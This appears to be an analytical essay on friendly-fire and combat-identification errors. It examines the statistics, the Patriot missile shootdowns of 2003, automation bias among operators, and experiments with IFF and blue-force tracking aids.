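This case offers evidence for blaming either the equipment or the pilots. The electronics left the helicopters unidentified, and a person looking at them then misidentified them as Hinds. But a pilot who has just had no proper answer to his IFF query already has a hint that the aircraft may be hostile, as the Stinger chiefs did with their constant "unknown". The case is therefore good evidence that trained pilots can misidentify aircraft even after a close look, but poor evidence of how often they would do so if no machine had first led them to expect an enemy.

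### The two percent figure

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that every survey with good data had found far more friendly fire casualties than the figure of about 2% that military writers had long assumed. Casualty forms had no entry for friendly fire, and in Vietnam the services filed such cases under headings like "misadventure". The better surveys relied on doctors who examined wounds and questioned survivors, or identified damage from weapons that only one side had. In the Gulf War of 1991, American tank shells left traces of uranium on whatever they hit. The 2003 figure below is preliminary and comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking* (2004), and the rest come from the Office of Technology Assessment.

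| US deaths surveyed | Number | Share from friendly fire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 99 | 13% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 392 | 15% |
| Bougainville, autopsies only | 91 | 24% |
| Vietnam, autopsies, 1967–68 | 500 | 10% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 148 | 24% |
| Iraq, March–April 2003 | 115 | about 11% |

The Vietnam figure is probably too low because it counts only casualties from four types of weapon that the enemy almost certainly did not have. The 1991 figure represents 35 deaths, and it seemed shocking mainly because people compared it with 2%.

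Friendly-fire percentages are not identification error rates, because they leave out encounters in which nobody fired on a friend, and most of the incidents had other causes. In an Army breakdown of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment, misidentification accounts for 26% and poor coordination for 45%. A RAND analyst studied 18 friendly-fire cases at the Army's National Training Center in California, where troops fight mock battles with lasers. Half of them would not have happened if the shooter had known where a neighbouring unit was. An IFF (identification friend or foe) device was the only thing that could have prevented the mistake in just a sixth of the cases.

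Even this kind of sorting is partly arbitrary. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide* describes a computer simulation of land combat in which giving everyone either perfect knowledge of positions or perfect identification eliminated friendly fire. Since either one would have prevented the same incidents, whoever classifies them has to choose which to call the missing cause.

Friendly fire's share of losses also depends on how good the enemy is. At the training centre, friendly direct fire accounted for only about 1% of the vehicles the visiting side lost. One likely reason is that the resident opposing force, which trains on the same ground all year, "kills" so many of the visitors. An army's friendly-fire percentage could therefore halve against a better enemy, even if its soldiers identified targets no more accurately.

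A count of aircraft shot down comes a little closer to measuring how often people misidentify targets unaided. Johnson and colleagues cite an estimate that Arab forces in the 1973 war brought down 85 aircraft with surface-to-air missiles, 45 of them their own. This is the share of "hostile" decisions that were wrong, and it depends heavily on how many friendly aircraft were in the air. Some of the missile crews also had radar, so they weren't all identifying aircraft unaided.

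The usual statistics, which count fratricides, are almost useless for estimating how often people misidentify aircraft, especially airliners. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a Pentagon analysis of training and combat in the 1990s in which ground forces were the victims in about 97% of fratricides. Fratricide statistics also exclude civilians, so they would not count the 290 people on Flight 655.

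### Why people see an enemy

The case histories are more useful for explaining errors than for estimating how common they are. In May 1941, British torpedo aircraft crews hunting the German battleship Bismarck attacked the British cruiser Sheffield, which looked nothing like the Bismarck. The Sheffield dodged the torpedoes. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes such errors to a general tendency to form a hypothesis and then look for evidence that supports it, when people should look for evidence against it.

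People who expect an enemy can even mistake a friendly signal for a hostile one. During the Battle of Britain, Canadian fighter pilots attacked three British Blenheims that they took for German bombers. The Blenheims fired yellow and red recognition flares, but some of the pilots thought the flares were tracer bullets. The leader of the first section saw his mistake at the last second and pulled away, but the next section attacked anyway, and all three Blenheims were lost.

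The 1988 investigators' theory of scenario fulfilment is a version of this explanation, and the older cases make it more believable because pilots without computers made the same sort of mistake. But those cases do not show that expectation explains the false altitude reports, because pilots who mistook a cruiser for a battleship were judging a distant shape, while the Vincennes's displays gave altitude as a number.

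In a counter-example from 1991, a visible detail corrected a mistaken expectation. An American tank unit had just destroyed two Iraqi tanks when two more vehicles appeared, heading the same way. Everybody had reason to think they belonged to the same group, and a radio check had put all friendly vehicles behind the unit. One gunner noticed on his thermal sight that the vehicles had hot wheels, which is typical of American infantry carriers. He called out to hold fire, and the unit did. On the Vincennes, a crew member who noticed that the aircraft was climbing also spoke up, and Rogers acknowledged him, but it changed nothing. The gunner had seen a feature that ruled out the enemy, while the warning "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft) only added a second possibility.

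Time pressure is the best-measured factor, since Wright's observers were nearly six times as likely to be wrong about a jet when they answered early. The Office of Technology Assessment found that in many Gulf War incidents the shooter fired quickly even though he was in no immediate danger. Rogers had more reason to hurry. His crew had much longer than a Stinger team gets, but they spent that time in a gunfight, and the altitude reports went wrong only near the end. That timing is consistent with an effect of pressure, but also with several of the rival explanations.

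People also make a different kind of error, shooting a target they can clearly see is a friend. In *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task*, Wilson, Head and Helton (2013) gave a modified laser pistol to 13 adults, most of them with little experience of guns. The participants watched a doorway less than 6 metres away, where a researcher with a gun appeared every four seconds for about a second and a half. His cap faced backwards if he was an enemy and forwards if he was a friend. When 89% of the appearances were enemies, the participants shot 33% of the friends. When only 11% were enemies, they shot 1% of the friends. In both conditions they failed to shoot about 1% of the enemies.

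Poor eyesight can't explain the errors, because the same people could read the cap almost perfectly in the other condition. Wilson and colleagues think that repeated firing makes the trigger pull nearly automatic, so people cannot stop it in time when a friend appears. Consistent with this, faster shooters made more errors (a correlation of −0.64 between reaction time and errors). The comparison between the conditions is more convincing than either number, and the 33% should not be applied to soldiers because the sample is tiny and nobody's life was at stake.

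This mechanism could explain why gunners off Sicily kept firing once they had started, but it fits 1988 badly. Rogers made a single decision after minutes of reports. The launch required several people to complete a sequence of steps, some of which they got wrong and had to repeat. A reflex would not have lasted through the 20-odd button presses that had no effect. The crew had been shooting at boats, but missiles need different controls and a separate order.

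Deference to a colleague is a much better explanation. In July 1944 a faulty rack on an American lead bomber in Normandy released its load early, and the crews of the 15 other bombers in the group dropped theirs at once because they had orders to release when the leader did. The bombs killed 25 American soldiers. In northern Iraq, the lead F-15 pilot asked his wingman to confirm that the helicopters were Hinds and took the answer as agreement, although the wingman later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. These cases are weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody can rerun them with a more sceptical colleague. For 1988 there is at least direct testimony from the adviser who passed on what the operators told him without checking his own read-out.

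None of these people deferred to a computer, so a crew with simpler equipment could make the same kind of mistake, although the captain of the Sides did not.

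## What went wrong when Patriot classified aircraft as missiles?

On the Vincennes, a sailor typed the label "F-14", but in Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot software assigned the wrong labels. It classified a British Tornado as a missile diving on a radar and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot batteries shot down both aircraft, killing three aircrew.

The Patriot batteries were deployed mainly to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), in the public summary of a classified review, counted up to 40 US Patriot units and 22 allied ones. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. Over 30 days, the crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were guarding. The Board rated eight of these engagements as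 successes and the ninth as a probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period.

### From flight profile to missile symbol

Patriot's computer compares each track with programmed profiles of known threats. It uses speed, range, altitude and angle of descent to decide whether an object is an anti-radiation missile, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education. The lack of an IFF reply also counts towards that classification. If the track meets the criteria, the operators see a missile symbol.

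In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer picks out the threats and an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. These modes correspond roughly to levels five and six on Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation.

An engineer told John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, that the contractor had adapted the system's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Hawley (2017) recalls in *Patriot Wars* that the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in 1991, when crews needed it against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through every step. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita,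 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default.

Two soldiers sat at the screens in a battery's control station. They could query a track by IFF, call up its flight data, ask their battalion's command centre about it, or abort a missile in flight, but all of this took time.

### The Tornado

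Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down the second of two RAF Tornados returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that the aircraft's flight path matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile as it began its descent. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them, queried it by IFF and got no answer. They fired in self-defence and hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet.

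The Tornado's IFF had probably failed. Ground crew had checked it before engine start, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it had responded to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but it had not been loaded with the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry listed the missing codes as a contributory factor. But if the Tornado's whole IFF unit had lost power, a Mode 1 query would have failed too.

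An encrypted reply would have prevented the misclassification, so the aircraft's own equipment was partly at fault. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The British inquiry also blamed the software's criteria, which were very broad (lax, in signal detection terms) because the programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

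Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The British inquiry gives about one minute. The Cove counts three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. These figures may measure different intervals. One minute is the best estimate, because the British inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both sides, whereas Hawley's figure comes in an aside about ballistic missiles. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to engage early and trust the system.

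### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted targets checked again before the system fired. According to Hawley, batteries left the computer in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier near Karbala, in central Iraq, when the system reported a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's air battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare to fire, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the system fired as soon as a launcher was available, destroying one of the jets and killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

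*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports a different account from Central Command. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which marked it as one. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also detected the jet and concluded that a missile was heading for the battery. Each report made the others involved more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two Patriot missiles. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation by a reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, instead supports Hawley's account that an order to ready the launchers set off an automatic launch.

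The accounts also disagree about what the radar had detected. Central Command thought the operators had misidentified the jet. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference and says there was no missile. In his account, the interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. MIT Technology Review reports a hypothesis by Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, that nearby batteries had interfered with one another. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators cannot settle the question from recordings, as they did the airliner's altitude with the Vincennes's tapes.

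Neither the Post nor Riggs describes an IFF query of White's jet. If the track was false, a query would have proved little, since neither a non-existent object nor a ballistic missile can reply. Speed was a better check. Riggs's sources said that an operator could press a tab to see whether a target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriot missiles launched before anyone looked.

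About 100 miles further south, another battery's screen had just changed the other F/A-18 from "unknown" to a ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but its officers held fire while they examined the flight data. The next day, the screen of the battery that had fired on White showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the display and did not fire. Riggs's sources believed these tracks were friendly aircraft. His account of both episodes relies on unnamed soldiers, but it is the best evidence available of how Patriot crews behaved when they doubted the software.

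The Army had some warning of the problem. A battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but according to a later internal Army report, nobody told the units in Kuwait that supported the Marines. Riggs was in a command post in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

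### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot

The third incident, on 24 March, was a human misidentification prompted by a Patriot radar. According to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, the radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, and the pilot damaged the radar with an anti-radiation missile. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board wrote that the pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile site. An expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* thought the pilot had done the right thing, since he may have known only that a missile radar was tracking him.

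Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth on other crews in that position, who tried to break the radar's lock by dropping chaff, manoeuvring hard and making frantic calls to AWACS radar aircraft. They had the same electronic warning as the F-16 pilot and did not shoot, although holding fire would have been dangerous if the radar had been Iraqi.

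It is unclear how Patriot's software classified the F-16. In April 2003, StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reported that the system had tagged the jet "hostile" but had not fired. By June, StrategyPage (2003) reported instead that the crew had left the system on automatic while they sheltered from mortar fire, and that the software had apparently recognised the jet's IFF signal. If the June account is true, the unsupervised software identified the F-16 correctly, while the pilot misidentified the Patriot. The evidence for this is weak, because both accounts come from the same outlet and they conflict.

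### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

Hawley calculated that 18% of the engagements by US Patriot units in 2003 were fratricides, or two aircraft out of 11 engagements. The other nine were Iraqi missiles. If the engagements were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%. They were not, because the Army changed its procedures after the Tornado was shot down, and the new procedure played a part in the second shootdown. If the southern battery had obeyed its order to fire and hit the other F/A-18, the figure would have been 3 in 12, or 25%.

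Even with a much larger sample, this figure would not tell us how often Patriot misclassified aircraft. It is the share of engagements that were wrong, not the share of harmless aircraft that the system called hostile. The same few events give very different percentages, depending on the denominator:

| | Count | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagements that hit friendly aircraft | 2 of 11 | 18% |
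| Engagements of supposed ballistic missiles that hit friendly aircraft | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Engagements of supposed anti-radiation missiles that hit friendly aircraft | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Coalition sorties that ended in a Patriot shootdown | 2 of 41,000 | 0.005% |
| Threatening ballistic missiles that Patriot did not engage | 0 of 9 | 0% |

The fourth row is the closest to a false-alarm rate, but it is too low to describe the classifier because it counts only mistakes that ended in a shootdown. It leaves out the F/A-18 that the southern battery did not shoot down and the 15 tracks from the following day. Riggs refers to hundreds of false missile tracks in all. The 41,000 sorties are also not a count of how many times Patriot had to classify an aircraft, because some flights never came near a battery and others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that the possible observations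 ran into the millions.

The Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. When enemy objects are that rare, even a very good classifier produces mostly false alarms. If the software had judged each sortie once and misclassified only one aircraft in a thousand as a missile, it would have reported 41 false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The Board said that Patriot's largely automatic procedures would suit a heavy missile attack but were poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

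That low base rate also weakens the evidence from a missing transponder reply. The Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises. If it failed on just 1% of sorties, 410 friendly flights would have sent no encrypted reply. A rule that counts a missing reply as evidence of a missile can be no more reliable than the transponders, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix them.

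### What supervision does to the operator

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence school, asked Hawley's laboratory in 2004 to explain the shootdowns. He complained of operators who showed a "lack of vigilance" and trusted the automation absolutely. He also described their job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley thought the job itself caused much of the behaviour that worried Vane.

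He argues that designers automate every function they can and leave operators to watch the computer and step in when it is wrong, which people do poorly. Operators who are not controlling the system from moment to moment lose track of what is happening and have to work it out when an alarm comes. To overrule the computer, they need to understand tracks and threats at least as well as someone who classifies them by hand, but they get little practice. Hawley and colleagues describe these problems as loss of situational awareness and decay of skill. Because the computer is usually right, operators also learn to accept its output.

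According to Hawley, Patriot's developers knew the software made errors and relied on operators to catch them. Operational tests had shown that it misclassified tracks, but nobody tested whether crews could compensate, and their training never covered the problem.

Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people and watched crews train. This was a reasonable way to investigate two shootdowns, but unlike experiments that deliberately give people wrong advice, it cannot isolate the effect of supervision. However, Hawley had warned about automated air defence in an unpublished 1992 paper, and one of the Army's investigators told him that he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

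Unwarranted trust, the part of his argument that amounts to automation bias, fits the Tornado shootdown best. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide and no IFF response from the aircraft, and they accepted the missile symbol on their display. That was not foolish given what the Army had told them. Their trust was excessive only in light of test results they had never seen.

Trust in the system explains much less about the F/A-18 shootdown. By then commanders had put the launchers on standby because they no longer trusted the system to fire on its own. By Hawley's own account, the officer did not know, or forgot, that a ready launcher would fire automatically. This resembles the mistake at the Vincennes's IFF unit, where the operator misunderstood what his equipment was doing. Automation also made the error possible, since an order to get ready could not have launched anything on a manual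 system.

The evidence that automation eroded the crews' skills is even weaker. Hawley reports that after 1991 the Army gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers, so the crews of 2003 may never have had those skills.

### How much do training and missing links explain?

Most of the causes listed by the British inquiry have little to do with the psychology of supervision. The battery that shot down the Tornado could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It therefore had no wider picture of the air traffic around it. The inquiry thought that with a better picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The crew had trained on generic threats and had little practice at spotting false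 alarms. The planners who set the return route had not allowed for where the Patriots were. On this view, a fully manual crew in the same place would also have been badly prepared and would have known little about the surrounding air traffic.

The Defense Science Board made a similar complaint about the whole theatre. Commanders assumed that Patriot, AWACS and Aegis ships routinely shared and matched their tracks, but the links and software to do this did not exist.

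Better links might have saved the Tornado, but White was shot down even though the batteries and the command centre were exchanging data. The shared data made everyone more confident in the same mistake. Agreement between two radars is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same error. These batteries used the same kind of radar and software, and if Postol is right about interference, their closeness to each other may have helped cause the error.

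The investigators also disagreed about how much to blame individuals. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because he had not aborted the missiles in flight. Hawley called this hindsight bias, and Central Command decided not to discipline anyone.

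Hawley accepts much of the case about training and command climate, and supplies some of the evidence for it. He says the Army's culture after 1991 encouraged crews to trust the system "without question", and its training consisted of rote drills. But he questions whether better training would be enough. In 2017 he wrote that he no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant for people who supervise such a system. If Riggs's sources are right, the southern battery is a counter-example, because its officers overruled both the display and an order. But they were further from the supposed missile and had more time to think.

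In 2006 the Army tested new software and a larger command post that gave more people a view of the air battle. Fratricides were still "all-too-frequent" during the test, according to Hawley, who had already warned that the soldiers were not reaching their training objectives. But the system was also dropping tracks, matching them wrongly and losing its network connections, so either the crews or the equipment could have caused the fratricides.

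The Army eventually changed the controls. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a feature called Weapon Safe, which keeps the system from firing until an operator explicitly consents. It prevents accidents in which readying a launcher fires a missile, but it would not have stopped a crew that consented because they believed the symbol was correct.

### Doctrine or software?

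Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. They say the two systems have very similar functions, and that each can identify tracks and fire without human input. They argue that the Army organised itself to favour the machine's decisions, while the Navy favoured people's. A Patriot control station has two operators, but on an Aegis ship several qualified sailors help to identify a track, even when the system is in an autonomous mode. The Navy's training material also warns that IFF equipment may malfunction.

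The two systems' software differs more than this comparison suggests. According to the study itself, Aegis crews can switch on rules for sending IFF queries, assigning identities and removing clutter, separately or together. Hawley's main objection to Patriot's automatic mode is that it is mostly all or nothing, giving operators few points at which to influence it. A Navy crew using Patriot's software could not simply have worked the way Navy crews do on Aegis.

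The 1988 case is also an imperfect comparison. Aegis left the crew to identify the type of aircraft, although Kahn and colleagues write that it identified Flight 655 as civilian and that the crew failed to recognise this. They are right that the Vincennes's crew relied too little on their displays, but the crew did not overrule a correct classification. The two crews also faced different problems, since the Vincennes's crew had about seven minutes to identify an aircraft, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to respond to a supposed missile.

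Navy doctrine probably would not have saved the Tornado. Under the 1991 Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote, a crew should get as many air units as possible on to a contact that gives no IFF reply, but must assume the contact is an enemy if time is short. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide about an approaching object that gave no IFF reply, and could consult others only by radio relayed through a neighbouring battery.

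Comparing Patriot crews with each other is a better test, because they had the same system. The system displayed false ballistic missiles to the battery that fired on White, to the battery to the south, and to the first battery again a day later, but only one of these episodes ended in a launch. Software therefore accounts for the wrong classifications, while time, orders and the crew's recent experience determined whether it fired. Holding fire is also risky, because a crew that ignores 15 missile symbols after it has stopped believing them would probably ignore a real missile too. In signal-detection terms, the crew has raised its criterion for firing without getting better at distinguishing real missiles from false ones.

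### Would a person with raw radar data have seen a missile?

An operator who checked the flight data would probably have doubted that the F/A-18 was a missile, provided the data showed the jet's own speed. Riggs puts the speed of the Iraqi missiles at up to three times that of sound, and the officers to the south apparently needed only the flight data to doubt the symbol. Checking might not have helped if Hawley is right that interference created the track, because the speed recorded for a false track might also have looked like a missile's and reassured the operator that the symbol was correct.

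The Tornado is a harder case because it was descending towards the battery and did not answer IFF. But it was one of a pair, as The Cove points out, and two objects returning together look more like aircraft than like a missile. Someone plotting the echoes by hand would most likely have called it an unidentified aircraft.

Labelling the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile" might not have prevented the 1988 shootdown. Admiral Crowe thought the Vincennes would probably have fired anyway. In 2003 the same label would probably have saved the Tornado, because the Patriots had no assigned role against aircraft and the crew fired under rules for self-defence against anti-radiation missiles. Patriot's classification of the Tornado as a missile mattered more than the F-14 tag on the Vincennes did, because it made the aircraft a target the crew was allowed to shoot at.

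A battery without automation would also have struggled to stop the nine ballistic missiles. Even Hawley, who had argued against automatic mode since the 1990s, considers those engagements too fast and complex for a person to control step by step. Riggs reports that commanders credited the first interception with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. The narrower criteria the British inquiry wanted could have prevented the Tornado's misclassification without weakening the defence against ballistic missiles. They would not have helped White, because the software mistook his jet for a kind of missile that Iraq was firing.

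## Do automated aids reduce identification errors in experiments?

Experiments can count the friendly targets that people could have shot but didn't, which combat records don't show, and can test the same people on the same task with and without an aid. One Canadian and one American experiment made this comparison using devices that tell a soldier which targets are friendly. In both, a device with current information cut the share of friendly targets that people shot by about half or more. More recent experiments gave civilians and military cadets advice that was wrong about half the time, to see how often they would follow it.

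All the participants worked alone, and none sat at a radar console. The results are good evidence about how people use an identification aid, but only indirect evidence about the Vincennes.

### A blue light on the rifle

In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) had 24 adults guard a checkpoint in a commercial shooting game that Canada's defence research agency had modified. Computer-controlled soldiers walked into view one at a time. Friends and enemies differed in uniform, weapon and way of walking, and in whether they were aiming a rifle. A friend and an enemy each took every path, so players could not tell them apart by where they appeared.

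Each player did the task once with no aid, once with an IFF device on their rifle, and once with a friendly-force tracker, in varying order. When a player queried a target with the IFF device, a light turned blue for a friend and stayed dark for anyone else. Players could call up the tracker, a hand-held map that showed every friendly soldier as a blue dot. Both aids always gave correct information.

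With either aid, players shot more of the enemies and fewer of the friends. Bryant and Smith published the rates only as bar charts, but their statistical tests allow a rough reconstruction. The hit rate rose by about 10 percentage points, and the false-alarm rate fell by about 8. The false-alarm chart only goes up to 16%, so the rate without an aid was at most 16%, and the aids prevented roughly half or more of the shootings of friends. The experiment found no difference between the IFF device and the tracker in hits, false alarms or sensitivity, but with only 24 participants it could have missed one.

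The aids also affected how ready people were to shoot. Without an aid, players tended to hold fire. With the IFF device they showed almost no tendency either way. With the tracker they leaned towards shooting, possibly because a map of all friends makes any figure without a dot look like an enemy. But a second group used the same tracker without leaning towards shooting, and Bryant and Smith concluded that the type of aid was not the only influence. Their printed formula for the criterion, which measures this tendency, also has the opposite sign to their explanation of it, so this result is weak evidence.

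The instructions probably affected the results as much as the equipment did. Volunteers in earlier pilot studies had been so worried about shooting friends that they held back too much, so Bryant and Smith told their players that enemy fighters were planning to attack an orphanage and that nobody else could stop them. The unaided error rates partly reflect that story, and a different one would have changed the balance of hits and false alarms.

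### A map that is ten seconds old

In the second experiment, 24 new players had the tracker throughout (Bryant and Smith discarded the data of one who did very badly). They played four blocks in a fixed order. The map showed live positions in the first and fourth blocks, and positions from ten seconds earlier in the second and third. The players learned of the delay only before the third block.

Players hit more than 90% of the enemies in every block. Their false-alarm rate rose by about 18 percentage points (reconstructed as before) when the map was late. It returned to its earlier level when the map was live again, so tiredness or boredom is an unlikely cause. Telling players about the delay made no measurable difference.

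A late map was probably worse than no map. This experiment had no unaided round, but an 18-point rise puts the false-alarm rate above any charted for unaided players in the first experiment. This comparison warrants some caution because the two experiments used different groups of people.

The warning did not help, because players who knew the map was ten seconds late still could not tell from it which figures were friends. A soldier at walking pace covers about 14 metres in that time, so his dot no longer matches his position, and a figure without a dot may be a friend. The players should have gone back to looking at uniforms and weapons, but they did not do so enough. They had also just spent a whole block using the late map without knowing it was late, and a warning at the start might have worked better.

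Bryant and Smith interpret the result as a shift in criterion, because sensitivity did not differ significantly between blocks. That is doubtful, because the formula gives a lower sensitivity if people hit the same share of enemies and shoot many more friends. The individual scores varied so widely that the test could easily have missed a drop. The distinction matters in practice because orders to be more careful can correct a loose criterion but cannot replace information that the map no longer provides.

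An earlier experiment in the same simulator makes it more surprising that players did not become more careful when told that a device had become unreliable. Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, varied how consistently friends and enemies looked and behaved like their own side. When some friends looked or behaved unusually, players demanded much more evidence before they fired. Their hit rate changed, while their sensitivity and false-alarm rate stayed about the same. People can evidently become more careful when they see for themselves that a clue has become unreliable.

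A ten-second lag was a demanding standard at the time. Military exercises had used it as a goal, but trackers in the field typically lagged by several minutes. A tracker can also show a unit where its neighbours are before anybody comes into view, but this experiment did not test that use.

### Live ammunition

The American experiment is older, but it used soldiers and live ammunition. Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, had 12 US military police fire rifles at silhouettes that popped up 75 to 200 metres away. Friendly silhouettes wore the standard US Army camouflage of the time, and enemy ones wore tiger stripes. Each run presented five friends and ten enemies, for three to four seconds each. The soldiers were told to shoot all enemies on sight and to avoid shooting friends as far as possible.

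The rifle had a switch that simulated an IFF query, and the soldier heard the reply, "friend" or "unknown", through a headset. Each soldier did some runs with no aid, some with one that recognised every friend, and some with one that recognised only three of the five friends. Kogler told them beforehand which aid they had. They also wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, and the darkest approximated dusk.

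Kogler calls the imperfect aid "60% reliable", but its only errors were labeling two of the five friends "unknown". Real IFF devices tend to fail in the same way. Because the aid never labeled an enemy as a friend, the experiment could not test whether that error would make soldiers spare an enemy.

Kogler published the results for each soldier, which add up as follows:

| | No aid | Aid that recognised 60% of friends | Aid that recognised every friend |
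| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enemies shot (of 360) | 87% | 88% | 91% |
| Friends shot (of 180) | 46% | 21% | 0% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.2 | 2.0 | about 4 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.5 | −0.2 | about 0.7 |

Without an aid, z(0.867) is 1.11 and z(0.461) is −0.10, so sensitivity is 1.11 + 0.10 = 1.21 and the criterion is −½ (1.11 − 0.10), or about −0.5. With the imperfect aid, the z-values are 1.16 and −0.80, so sensitivity is about 1.96 and the criterion is about −0.2. The last column needs a small correction because a rate of exactly zero has no finite z-value. The figures pool all the soldiers and all the goggles, but the soldiers differed widely. Without an aid, one shot 14 of his 15 friendly targets and another shot only one.

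The soldiers told friend from enemy much better with either aid than without one. The aids did more than make them cautious, since the small differences in the number of enemies they shot were not statistically significant.

The aid did not slow soldiers down, even though a query took 1.9 seconds on average. They fired an average of 3.3 seconds after an enemy appeared with the aid and 3.4 seconds without it. Kogler thinks the aid's answer made the rest of the decision quicker. But the targets stayed up for only three to four seconds, so a soldier who took five seconds would have counted as missing the target and would not have raised the average.

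In Kogler's tests, the imperfect aid made a significant difference only with the darkest goggles, but comparisons for each pair of goggles are unreliable with only 12 soldiers. The pattern is clearer over the whole experiment, in which 11 of the 12 soldiers shot fewer friendly targets with the imperfect aid than with none.

### Did the imperfect aid cause new errors?

Kogler argued that soldiers who could barely see relied on the aid and shot friendly targets because it had labeled them "unknown". He warned that an unreliable aid might even increase friendly fire.

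His own counts let us check this. In the runs with the imperfect aid, the aid failed to recognise two friends, and no soldier shot more than two. In the runs with the perfect aid, nobody shot a friend. It is therefore very likely that the soldiers always spared targets the aid identified as friends, and that every friend they shot with the imperfect aid was an "unknown". If so, the useful comparison is between the friends that the aid missed and the friends that soldiers judged without any aid.

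| Light through the goggles | Friends shot, no aid | Friends shot, of those the imperfect aid missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 20 of 60 (33%) | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| 10% | 22 of 60 (37%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| 2% | 41 of 60 (68%) | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| All | 83 of 180 (46%) | 38 of 72 (53%) |

Soldiers shot only slightly more of the friends in the right-hand column, whom the aid labelled "unknown", than they shot without an aid. If they had deferred blindly to that label, they would have shot nearly all of them. In the darkest goggles, where Kogler saw the clearest misuse of the aid, the gap is three percentage points. Soldiers wearing those goggles shot most of the unrecognised friends, but they also shot most of the friends when they had no aid.

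At the unaided rate of 46%, participants would have shot about 33 of the 72 friends that the aid missed. They shot 38 (53%), so the aid may have caused about five extra errors while it prevented about 50. Chance could easily produce a difference of five, but the true effect could also be larger. With so few targets, the true error rate on friends the aid missed could be anywhere from about 7 points lower than the unaided rate to 20 points higher.

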